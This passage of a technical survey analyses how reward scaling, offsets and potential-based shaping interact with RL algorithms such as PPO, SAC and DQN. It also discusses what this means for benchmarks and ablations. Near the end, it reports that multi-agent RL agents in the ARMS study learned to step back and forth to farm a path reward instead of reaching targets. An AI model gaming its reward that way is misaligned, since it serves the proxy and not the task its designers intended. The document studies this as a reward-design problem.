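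Normalisation cancels the reward scale in PPO's policy loss but not in its value loss, because the critic still has to predict the larger returns. If the critic and policy share layers, the critic's gradients may dominate those layers. The critic's gradients can also shrink the policy's, because PPO implementations commonly limit the combined size of all gradients. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the policy's gradient has size 0.3 and the critic's has size 0.4. Their combined size is 0.5, so neither changes. If rewards 100 times as large raise the critic's gradient to 40, both gradients are shrunk by a factor of 80, and the policy's drops below 0.004. Adam can make up for a steady reduction, but not for one that varies from batch to batch.

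PPO's standard code therefore adjusts rewards before the algorithm uses them. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) lists these adjustments among several additions that have little to do with PPO's central idea. One scales rewards based on discounted rewards, and another clips them to a range such as −10 to 10. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that study found that PPO did equally well without its clipped objective, and that its predecessor TRPO matched it when given the same additions. The comparison tested the additions together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reward scaling.

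*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) compares over 50 implementation choices by training more than 250,000 agents in five simulated environments. It reports that the three most important are normalising the agent's observations, choosing the network's initial weights, and lowering the learning rate during training. Reward scaling is not among them, but results from five environments of one type can't show what happens when the rewards are a thousand times larger.

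#### SAC

SAC maximises reward plus α times the policy's entropy. If the designer multiplies the reward by k, the objective at each step becomes

$$k\,r + \alpha H = k\left(r + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,H\right)$$

where H is the entropy. The k outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by k is the same as dividing the entropy weight by k. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) uses this to leave α out of its formulas altogether.

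Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with Q-values of 1 and 2. With α = 1, SAC's ideal policy picks the better action 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 99.995 per cent if rewards are ten times as large, and falls to 52 per cent if they are a tenth as large. For a fixed α, reward scale therefore changes SAC's ideal policy as well as how fast SAC learns.

Later versions of SAC automatically adjust α to meet a lower bound on the policy's entropy, as *SACn* (2025) explains. If the rewards grow tenfold, α can grow tenfold too, which restores the original balance between reward and entropy. The critics' targets are still larger, though, and α takes time to adjust.

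### Adding a constant

With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises every true value by 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. The values in a Q-learning table that starts at zero are now far too low. Suppose the agent is in a state with four untried actions, the original reward is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The value of the first action it tries rises to 0.1 while the other three stay at 0, so the agent keeps repeating that action except when ε-greedy exploration picks another.

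Subtracting 1 has the opposite effect. The first action's value falls to −0.1, so the agent moves on to the untried actions, as it does with the sparse reward of −1 per step. The designer could get the same behaviour from the original reward by starting every value in the table at 100.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) extends this equivalence to deep value networks, whose starting values are harder to set directly. Negative shifts encouraged exploration, while positive shifts made agents stick to what they knew. Positive shifts can help when an agent learns from a fixed set of old data, because it can't try unfamiliar actions to find out whether it has overestimated them.

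In policy gradient methods, a baseline cancels a constant added to every return. If adding 100 raises the returns of two actions from 10 and 11 to 110 and 111, the baseline rises from 10.5 to 110.5, and the weights on the two actions stay at −0.5 and 0.5. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't affect policy gradients with normalised returns. The proof assumes that every return changes by the same total. When the constant is added to each reward in a finite episode, returns from late steps contain fewer copies of it, so subtracting one average doesn't remove it completely.

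A learned baseline also takes time to adjust. While it is still at 10.5, the weights on the two actions are 99.5 and 100.5, so every action the agent tries becomes more likely and the difference between the two is hard to detect. Normalising the advantages removes most of this shared increase, but the critic still has to learn it.

This may be why PPO does worse with an offset than the algebra suggests. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested DQN, PPO, SAC, DDPG and a variant of DDPG on continuing versions of simulated robot tasks and Atari games. All five performed poorly when the rewards shared a large offset or the discount factor was high.

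Both problems come from a large constant shared by all the values. If an agent averages a reward of 2 per step, its values are around 200 with a discount factor of 0.99 and around 2,000 with 0.999. A network needs to be accurate to within 0.05 per cent to distinguish an action worth 2,000 from one worth 2,001.

*Reward Centering* (2024) proposes subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. If a designer adds 1 to all the rewards, the average also rises by 1, so the subtraction cancels the change. When Wan and colleagues added this step, the algorithms were no longer sensitive to such offsets, and results improved on many tasks without getting worse on the others. Very high discount factors still hurt performance, but much less than before.

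#### When an offset can't help PPO

PPO mostly cancels offsets, so it also misses their benefits. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, gave PPO a single choice among 100 actions. Half the actions had a reward of 0, nearly all the others had about 0.5, and one had an average of 1. In about half the runs, PPO settled on the mediocre actions. It made them more likely before it had tried the best one, which then became less and less likely to be tried. Even with a learning rate 100 times lower, 15 per cent of runs failed. A version of PPO that penalises large changes to the policy, instead of clipping them, succeeded in all 20 runs.

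Subtracting 1 from these rewards would solve the problem for a Q-learning table that starts at zero. The estimated values of the mediocre actions would fall to about −0.5, so the agent would keep trying new actions until it found the best. In PPO with normalised advantages, the subtraction would not change the policy's updates.

#### The OneMax experiments

*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested offsets on OneMax, a problem with a known near-optimal solution. A search program must find a hidden string of n bits and learns only how many bits of each guess are right. At each step, an agent chooses the population size, which determines how many guesses the program evaluates. The task metric is the total number of evaluations, and the agent's reward at each step is the improvement in correct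 bits minus the number of evaluations in that step.

The researchers trained DDQN agents with a discount factor of 0.99 and added a constant to every reward. They ran each version ten times for 500,000 steps. The table shows the average number of evaluations for the best policies found in training, where lower is better.

| Added to every reward | 50 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
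| +5 | 282 | 679 | 1,578 | 2,564 |
| +1 | 283 | 681 | 1,579 | 2,581 |
| 0 | 271 | 644 | 1,409 | 2,500 |
| −1 | 250 | 568 | 1,315 | 2,112 |
| −3 | 252 | 542 | 1,195 | 1,944 |
| −5 | 250 | 552 | 1,134 | 1,835 |
| Rule derived from theory | 274 | 593 | 1,249 | 1,889 |
| Near-optimal policy | 246 | 531 | 1,122 | 1,725 |

Adding any of the negative constants to the reward worked better than adding any of the positive ones. Without an offset, agents tended to get stuck on the smallest population size, which takes little computation per step but makes slow progress. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. With the negative offset, agents changed their policies more during training. Raising ε from 0.2 to as much as 0.5 had barely helped, so more random actions did not have the same effect as the optimistic values produced by the offset.

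Another possible explanation is that the constant changes which policy is best, which can happen because OneMax runs end. The smallest population uses about two evaluations per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, its total discounted penalty is at most 2/0.01 = 200, however long the search takes. Discounting therefore greatly reduces the penalty for being slow. Subtracting 3 from every reward raises that limit to 500 and makes finishing more attractive. Adding 3 turns the penalty for a slow step into a reward of 1. This can't fully explain the results for positive offsets, since adding 1 still leaves a penalty on slow steps and did just as badly.

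A follow-up provides some evidence on this. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, varied the discount factor and also tested PPO. They calculated the negative offset automatically from rewards collected before training. These are the results for 300 bits:

| Discount factor | DDQN, no offset | DDQN, negative offset | PPO, no offset |
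|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,463 | 2,179 | 2,554 |
| 0.99 | 2,585 | 1,797 | 2,559 |
| 0.995 | 2,160 | 1,858 | 2,520 |
| 0.9998 | 1,840 | 1,910 | 2,520 |
| 1 | 1,809 | 1,885 | 2,547 |

Without discounting, DDQN did almost as well with no offset as it had with an offset and a discount factor of 0.99. The agent could therefore learn from the original reward once it gave full weight to later costs, which suggests that discounting was a large part of the problem. The offset still helped on smaller problems, where it kept the agents closer to the rule from theory throughout training.

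The offset's effect also depends on the discount factor. In a task that never ends, subtracting 3 from every reward lowers the values by 300 at a discount factor of 0.99 and by 15,000 at 0.9998. The researchers expected the gradients to explode as the discount factor approached 1. The gradients rose sharply and then levelled off, perhaps because the runs end. Over 150 steps, subtracting 3 from every reward lowers an undiscounted return by at most 450.

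PPO did badly at every discount factor. An entropy bonus, four times as much training and a search over 43 combinations of settings didn't fix it. The researchers suggest that PPO suffers more from the large random variation in returns over long episodes. They didn't test offsets with PPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether PPO's baseline would have cancelled them.

Dividing the rewards by n tested the effect of scale in both algorithms. At 300 bits, it reduced the number of evaluations by 28 per cent for DDQN and 6 per cent for PPO. DDQN's good policies appeared early in training and did not last. The PPO implementation always normalised its advantages, so the smaller rewards could affect its policy only through the critic.

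### Adding a potential

Starting a Q-learning table at 100 had the same effect as subtracting 1 from every reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves the general version. One learner receives potential-based shaping and has a table Q. The other receives only the original reward, but its table Q′ starts higher by the potential of each state:

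$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$$

The proof shows that this equation remains true after every update, as long as both learners see the same steps. Suppose it holds before a step from s to s′ with reward r. The error that the second learner corrects is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a)$$

Replacing Q′ with Q + Φ gives

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

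The potential Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can move outside the maximum:

$$r + \left[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

This is the same error that the first learner corrects, and the term in square brackets is the shaping reward. Both tables change by the same amount, so they still differ by Φ(s).

For example, let γ be 0.9, the learning rate 0.5 and the reward 0, with potentials of 2 in the first state and 4 in the next. The shaped learner starts with values of 0, receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 and updates its value for the first state to 0.8. The unshaped learner starts with values equal to the potentials, so its target is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and its value for the first state moves from 2 to 2.8, which is still 2 higher than the shaped learner's.

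Within a state, the two tables differ by the same amount for every action, so greedy, ε-greedy and softmax agents choose in the same way with either. A designer using a table can therefore set the starting values instead of shaping the reward. The equivalence doesn't hold for potentials that change during training, and it is only approximate for a network, where an update for one state also changes the values of others.

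#### Choosing the level of the potential

If potentials act as starting values, their overall level matters as much as the differences between them. Wiewiora notes that when starting values are too low, the time to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas it grows only polynomially with optimistic values in a deterministic environment.

A designer can get this optimism by choosing potentials at or above the best achievable return. The true values in the shaped task are then zero or less, so an agent whose estimates start at zero is optimistic. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, calculate such upper bounds from records of other agents' behaviour, allowing for the possibility that those agents acted on information the learner won't have. In their example of a walking robot, the true values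 of being unstable and stable are 5.0 and 5.5. Standard estimates from a clumsy demonstrator's data are −23 and −42, so a potential based on them would penalise the robot for steadying itself. They prove that shaping with their bounds gives a lower regret guarantee for an algorithm designed to explore optimistically.

Too much optimism is also wasteful. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* tested different initial Q-values on a 25 × 25 grid, using the true best return from each state as the potential. Only the best action then avoids a negative shaped reward, which should make the task very easy, but Q-learning agents whose tables started at 1 or −1 failed to learn it in 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 1 had to try every action repeatedly to bring its value down, while for agents that started at −1, even a bad action could have a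 higher value than the untried ones. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly but took a long time to settle, and agents that started just below 0 did best.

The remedy is to shift all the potentials, except those of terminal states, to match the table. If every entry starts at Q₀ and an ordinary step has a reward of r, the new potential is

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) - \frac{b}{1-\gamma}, \qquad b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_0 - r$$

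With γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 1 and r = 0, b is 0.05 and the potentials drop by 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is the same as starting the table 1 lower, at zero. A second set of tests used potentials based on distance to the goal, with starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each value, only the agents with the matching shift found the shortest route within 250,000 steps.

The shift worked less reliably when each step had a reward of −1. With initial values of zero, b is 1 and the potentials drop by 20. Because the potential at the end of an episode stays at zero, the shaping reward for the last step rises by 20 wherever the episode ends, even if the agent has run out of time. In some runs, the agent kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out and never learned the route.

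The size of the shift also affected DQN on two standard control tasks. On Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 per step for balancing a pole, positive values of b ruined performance. On Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 per step until it gets a car up a hill, b = 1 worked best, which matches the formula's prediction if the network's starting values are close to zero.

#### Complete and shortened returns

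With policy gradients, the effect of a potential depends on how the algorithm estimates returns. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that the complete shaped return from a state s is the original return minus Φ(s). In REINFORCE, the weight on an action becomes

$$G_t - \Phi(s_t) - b(s_t)$$

so the potential is just another baseline. It can reduce noise if it is close to the true value of the state, but it can't change the average direction of the update. If the algorithm already learns a good baseline, that baseline adjusts to the shaping and the potential adds nothing.

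This changes when the algorithm shortens returns. Generalised advantage estimation, which PPO normally uses, multiplies the weight on later errors by λ at each step as well as by γ. The shaping rewards then no longer cancel. Leaving out the critic, their sum is

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\lambda)\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\lambda\,\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^3\lambda^2\,\Phi(s_3) + \dots\right]$$

At λ = 1 the bracket disappears, leaving only the baseline. At lower values of λ, the potentials of the next few states affect the update, so an action that leads to a more promising state gets credit immediately.

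Suppose the only reward is 100 steps away, γ is 0.99, λ is 0.95 and the critic still predicts zero everywhere. That reward has a weight of about 0.002, compared with 0.37 in a complete return. Without shaping, the agent learns almost nothing about its early actions from one success, but shaping with a sensible potential lets it distinguish good early actions from bad ones at the next step.

The benefit lasts only until the critic is accurate. The critic then predicts the original value minus Φ(s), and the potential cancels again. For an actor-critic algorithm, adding a potential is like starting the critic at Φ. Schulman and colleagues show that if the critic's own values are used as the potential, the shaped reward at each step equals the error δ that the algorithm already uses.

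SAC's critics bootstrap from one step to the next, so a potential affects them much as it affects Q-learning. The actor compares actions within a state, and Φ(s) is the same for all of them. If the critics are accurate, the potential therefore changes neither the policy nor the right value of α.

### What an agent can learn in a fixed budget

Most of these effects fade if training goes on long enough and the algorithm converges. With a fixed α, however, the scale of the reward still changes the policy that SAC converges to. In practice, the designer has a fixed number of training steps, and the discount factor and learning rate determine which rewards the agent can learn from within those steps.

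To learn to walk forwards, an agent in a corridor 50 steps from a goal has to detect the difference in value between a step forwards and a step back. The table compares the two common sparse rewards, which both rank all policies in the same order in this corridor.

| Discount factor | Reward of 1 at the goal: value | Difference | Reward of −1 per step: value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.001 | −9.9 | 0.01 |
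| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.012 | −39.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.002 | −48.8 | 1.9 |

With a reward at the goal, the difference in value between the direct route and a two-step detour is largest at the middle discount factor. At 0.9, the goal is too far away to affect the value much, and at 0.999, the detour barely lowers it. Schaul and colleagues put the random variation in an untrained value network's output at about 0.01, which is larger than the difference in both cases. With −1 per step, the difference grows as the discount factor rises, and at 0.999 it is about 4 per cent of the value, compared with 0.2 per cent for the goal reward. A designer who raises the discount factor to cover a longer task may therefore need to change the reward as well.

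The learning rate sets how quickly the agent can correct a bad start. Suppose the designer adds 1 to every reward, the discount factor is 0.99 and the value table starts at zero. Each entry has to rise by 100, but bootstrapping updates it toward 1 plus 0.99 times another entry that is also too low. With a learning rate of 0.1 and equal updates to all entries, each needs about 4,600 updates to get within 1 of its new value. With complete returns, about 44 would be enough. If the discount factor were 0.9, the entries would have to rise by only 10, which would take about 230 updates with bootstrapping. A higher learning rate would speed this up but make the estimates noisier.

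Offsets do even more harm when a program mishandles time limits, which is a common mistake. When a time limit interrupts a run, the algorithm should estimate what the agent would have earned afterwards. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, treating the cut-off as a real ending, with a value of zero, is an error that corrupts the estimates for nearby states. If the original values were positive, adding 1 to every reward at a discount factor of 0.99 increases the error at the cut-off by 100.

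The table below compares the three changes in a continuing task. In this comparison, Q-learning starts with all its value estimates at zero and explores with ε-greedy, and PPO normalises its advantages.

| Algorithm | Multiply by k | Add c | Add a potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | Same choices | More exploration if c is negative, less if it is positive | Same as starting the table at Φ |
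| DQN and DDQN | Larger errors and gradients if k is above 1 | As in a table, but the network also has to learn a large shared value | Roughly the same as different starting values |
| REINFORCE with complete returns | Same as multiplying the learning rate by k | Cancels once the baseline has adjusted | Acts as a baseline |
| PPO | Cancels in the policy loss but not in the value loss | Mostly cancels for the policy, but the critic has to learn it | Like starting the critic at Φ; matters while the critic is inaccurate and λ is below 1 |
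| SAC | Same as dividing a fixed α by k; an automatic α adjusts | No direct effect on the policy, but the critics have to learn it | Like starting the critics at Φ |

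## Experiments that give the same rewards to several algorithms

The arithmetic in the last section predicts that a change of reward will affect some algorithms more than others. To test this, researchers have to train at least two algorithms on each of at least two rewards and judge all the policies by one task metric. Suppose the policies succeed this often:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
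| Algorithm A | 80% | 70% |
| Algorithm B | 30% | 60% |

Switching from reward 1 to reward 2 lowers A's success by 10 points and raises B's by 30, so the effect of the switch depends on the algorithm. It also shrinks A's lead from 50 points to 10, which a reader could not tell from the column for reward 1 alone.

Several recent studies compared algorithms under only one reward. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for robots that imitate recorded movements, used one reward and one settings file to train a simulated humanoid with PPO, SAC and TD3 (a version of DDPG with two critics). PPO reached a return of about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) compared the same three algorithms under a different reward, and PPO came last. Its policies ran about 60 metres in ten seconds, while those of TD3 and SAC ran about 100. The two studies'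 tasks and settings also differed, so the reward may have had nothing to do with the change in order.

Two algorithms given the same reward can also end up learning from different values. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) compared the two on a two-armed space robot with the same task and reward, but PPO normalised the rewards before learning from them and SAC did not. SAC's policy can depend on the scale of the rewards.

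Other studies vary the reward but barely vary the algorithm. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) generated about ten million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and lava. About 5,000 of them made the intended policy optimal, but Q-learning agents learned that policy much faster with some of these rewards than with others. The paper recommends rewards that make the best action's value clearly higher than the second best's. Almost all of its tests used Q-learning, so a reward that lets Q-learning learn quickly could still be slow for PPO.

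### Reward overfitting in Hungry Thirsty

Booth and colleagues filled in many more cells of the table, using Hungry Thirsty, the grid game with food and water. Let M(r, D) be the average task metric of policies trained with reward r in a set of learning contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a smaller set D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad\text{and}\quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D)$$

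In the table above, reward 1 is overfit to algorithm A. It scores higher than reward 2 with that algorithm, 80 to 70, but averages 55 across both algorithms, compared with 65 for reward 2. Whether a reward counts as overfit depends on which contexts D includes and how much weight each gets. For a designer who will only use algorithm A, reward 1 is the better choice.

#### Changing the settings of one algorithm

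The researchers began with Q-learning and 5,196 rewards. They built the rewards by giving each of the four entries one of nine values between −1 and 1 and dropping combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten agents per reward for 2,000 episodes, with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and separately with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25. Each agent's score was the number of steps it spent without hunger over all of training, so a reward also scored badly if its agents were slow to learn good behaviour.

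The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] produced one of the widest gaps. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained with it averaged about 6 steps without hunger per 200-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 47 with 0.8. The size of the values probably explains much of this difference. If the table starts at zero, its entries have to fall towards −100 with a discount factor of 0.99 but only towards −5 with 0.8, so the optimism that drives exploration lasts much longer at 0.99.

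The best reward also changed with the discount factor. It was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] at 0.99 and [−1, −1, 0, 1] at 0.5. The first is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 at every step. It therefore has the same best policies as the task metric, and subtracting a small constant is the kind of change that makes Q-learning explore. Booth and colleagues then compared the best reward for each setting with the top three from another setting, over 1,000 new runs each. A setting's own best reward did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

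#### Changing the algorithm

Deep networks took 3 to 11 minutes per agent to train, so the researchers compared the algorithms on fewer rewards. They chose 107 that the experts in their user study had tried and that encoded the task in at least the easier layouts. They trained PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning agents on each reward for 5,000 episodes, again with ten runs.

To measure agreement, they ranked the rewards by score in each context and calculated Kendall's τ_b between the rankings. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses the same formula, but on pairs of trajectories instead of pairs of rewards. A value of 0 means that the two rankings agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

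| Rewards | Contexts compared | τ_b | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | < 0.01 |
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | < 0.01 |
| 5,196 | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | < 0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 0.87 |
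| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 0.62 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 0.41 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 0.29 |

Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.25 means that PPO and A2C put about 62 per cent of pairs in the same order. For PPO and DDQN the figure is 48 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

PPO and A2C were also the only two algorithms with the same best reward, which was the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1]. None of the experts' shaped rewards did better with either algorithm. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the two algorithms, which use the reward in nearly the same way.

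The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. DDQN's agents therefore went without hunger for about 46 steps per episode, while A2C's did so for one step every 47 episodes. To check whether this difference was due to chance, Booth and colleagues trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The new averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, so just over half of the gap remained. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a case because it is extreme, and the remaining difference was still statistically significant.

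The reward may explain part of A2C's failure. Like Participant 25's reward, described earlier, it is positive when the agent is hungry but not thirsty. A rough calculation suggests that the best policy is again to stay at the water when food and water are in opposite corners of the 6 × 6 grid. In those layouts, an A2C agent that never ate may have optimised the reward better than a DDQN agent that did.

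### What the experts settled on

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 30 participants in their user study. Of these, 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that encoded the task in the easiest layouts. The researchers trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C, rather than each participant's own algorithm and settings, on every reward the participant had tried. They counted a participant as having overfit if, with any of the three algorithms, another of those rewards beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 over 5,000 episodes. Fifteen of the 22 (68 per cent) had overfit by this measure.

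Participant 20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The two rewards differ mainly in scale, and the submitted one is about 100 times as large. DDQN's sensitivity to reward scale could explain the lower score.

Some cases may be less dramatic. A margin of 20,000 is four steps per 200-step episode. Someone who tried four rewards has three alternatives to the submitted one, and testing each with three algorithms gives nine comparisons that could exceed that margin. The ten-run averages are noisy enough for some to do so by luck.

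The test also covers only half of the definition, because the researchers did not check whether the submitted rewards were better in the participants' own contexts. Some participants may have chosen badly. The 68 per cent is therefore good evidence that experts often discard a reward that would have suited another algorithm better, but weaker evidence that they do so because they are tuning to their own algorithm.

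### How much of the disagreement is real

Noise lowers rank correlations even if the algorithms agree. If two algorithms' true average scores had an ordinary correlation of 0.5, but chance accounted for half the variation in each set of ten-run averages, the measured correlation would be about 0.25. Kendall's τ_b shrinks in a similar way. The fall in DDQN's average from 232,055 to 139,000 suggests that the noise in these experiments was large. Training the same algorithm twice with different random seeds and correlating the two rankings would help show how much the noise matters. If two DDQN rankings had a correlation of only 0.3, a correlation near zero between DDQN and PPO would be much less striking.

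The choice of rewards probably lowered the correlations too. The researchers left out many rewards that encode the wrong task, which would have scored badly with every algorithm and so raised the correlations. This was reasonable, because designers choose among plausible rewards, but it means the correlations do not apply to all possible rewards.

The τ_b of −0.04 for PPO and DDQN is not compatible with strong agreement between the measured rankings. With 107 rewards, however, the uncertainty in τ_b is roughly 0.15 in either direction, so the result is compatible with a weak positive correlation of 0.1. The high p-values in the table therefore do not prove that the rankings are independent.

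Each algorithm also ran with one standard group of settings. Changing the discount factor alone reordered the ranking for Q-learning, so some of the disagreement between PPO and DDQN may come from their settings rather than the algorithms themselves. All the experiments used one small grid game. The repeated runs establish that a reward can work in one context and fail in another, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

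### Search problems and robots

In *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search*, Molinghen, Delecluse and colleagues (2026) tested several algorithms on local search, where a program improves a solution through small changes, such as moving one stop on a delivery route. The agent chooses which kind of change to try next. They used half of the problem instances to tune the settings and the rest to compare results, with ten random seeds. They measured the gap between the best solution found and the best one known.

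One study compared two rewards on two routing problems. One reward was based on the logarithm of each improvement, and the other also took computing time into account. The choice between them affected PPO's results less than DDQN's. On the pickup and delivery problem, DDQN matched most other methods with the reward that included time, but stalled at a gap of about 33 per cent with the logarithmic one. DDQN did even worse with a third reward, the plain improvement in cost. This reward's values spanned several orders of magnitude, and tuning set DDQN's exploration rate ε to almost 1, so it chose actions almost entirely at random.

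Molinghen and colleagues explain that DDQN chooses actions directly from its Q-values, so errors in those values affect its behaviour immediately, whereas PPO uses its value estimates only to train the policy. This is plausible, and in the earlier OneMax experiments, rescaling the rewards also changed DDQN's results more than PPO's. But normalised advantages, which are standard in PPO, would also make it less sensitive to rescaling, and the researchers say that the reasons for PPO's stability need further study.

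Bandit algorithms, which estimate only the immediate reward of each action, did at least as well with the logarithmic reward as with the other one, while PPO and DDQN showed no consistent preference. The logarithm may explain the difference. Three improvements of 10 give a total reward of 3, while a single improvement of 100 gives only 2, although it lowers the cost by more. This can lead an algorithm that adds up rewards over time to prefer the smaller improvements, but it doesn't affect one that considers only the immediate reward.

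Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, found a reversal like the one in the table at the start of this section. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk, using PPO and FastTD3, their faster version of TD3. An existing reward that developers had tuned for PPO produced a natural walk with PPO but abrupt arm movements with FastTD3. The researchers then strengthened the reward's penalties until FastTD3 walked smoothly. With this new reward, PPO trained slowly and walked too slowly to be useful. The researchers judged the walks by eye, so the size of the effect is unknown.

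In *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) trained TD3 and SAC in eight simulated environments, each with three rewards: a dense one, a sparse one, and one that penalised every action and gave a positive reward only at the goal. They ran each combination 20 times without retuning the algorithms for each reward. In a pendulum task, SAC did well with the sparse reward, but with the action penalty none of its 20 runs reached the goal. Under that penalty, an agent that hasn't yet found the goal gets its best return by doing nothing.

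Each policy's score was its return under the reward it was trained on, so most of these scores cannot be compared across rewards. The pendulum result is an exception because reaching the goal means the same thing under both rewards.

#### When two algorithms agree

In Abboud and Gal's *ARMS* (2026), the choice of algorithm mattered less. Between 8 and 32 agents had to reach a series of targets on a grid without blocking one another. They earned a small reward for each point they reached on a planned path, but received these rewards only every 20 steps. The researchers compared this delayed reward with one that added a potential based on distance, and with a dense reward that a network learned by ranking stretches of behaviour.

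The learned reward generally did best with both algorithms tested, IPPO and MAPPO. This is limited evidence that the result holds across algorithms, because both are versions of PPO and differ mainly in whether the critic uses one agent's observations or all agents' observations.

The study also shows why the choice of task metric matters. With 16 agents and IPPO, the learned reward raised the accumulated path reward to 2,156, from 1,213 without shaping. But the group reached only about one target every two episodes, because agents had learned to step back and forth to collect the path reward repeatedly. With a higher exploration setting, the group reached about eight targets per episode. Abboud and Gal's table of targets reached covers only the learned reward, so it does not show which of the three rewards worked best for the actual task.

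### What this means for benchmarks and ablations

A benchmark that fixes one training reward can favour the methods that suit that reward. The developers of Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, replaced its dense rewards with a new set without documenting the change. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) retested methods that other researchers had been comparing across the two versions. The table shows success rates on ten tasks for three SAC-based methods that each train one agent on all the tasks.

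| Method | Published result | Retested, old reward | Retested, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

In the published results, Soft Modularization comes last by almost 14 points. When all three methods use the new reward, it narrowly comes first. Changing the reward raised PaCo's success by 47 points and Soft Modularization's by 13.5, so the published ranking reflected differences between rewards as well as between methods.

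McLean and colleagues attribute the improvement to the scale of the rewards. In one task, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one never exceeds 10. The new rewards also have more similar totals across tasks, which makes the Q-values easier to learn. MAML, a policy gradient method for adapting quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with both rewards. Its implementation refits the baseline directly to each batch of data, which keeps the advantages at a moderate size. RL² used PPO but did much worse with the old reward, probably because its policy takes the raw reward as an input. A method's algorithm is therefore not always enough to predict how the method will react to a change in reward.

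The same problem affects ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a method to see whether it helps. Suppose developers tune a reward for the full method, which then succeeds 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent when the component is removed. If a different reward would have brought the simpler version to 88 per cent, the component adds 2 percentage points rather than 20. Booth and colleagues warn that a drop in performance may show only that the reward was overfit to the full method.

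An unsuitable reward can also hide a component's benefit. Griesbach and D'Eramo tested an addition to SAC that makes the agent seek out situations where its value estimates are most wrong. It made little difference with dense rewards but helped considerably when the reward penalized every action.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the algorithm. A fair comparison would then keep the task metric fixed and give every method the same budget for tuning its training reward. The reward and the other settings should probably be tuned together. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) found that when PPO learned to land a simulated spacecraft, the best discount factor and the best λ for advantage estimation changed with the weight on one reward term, while the best learning rate hardly changed.

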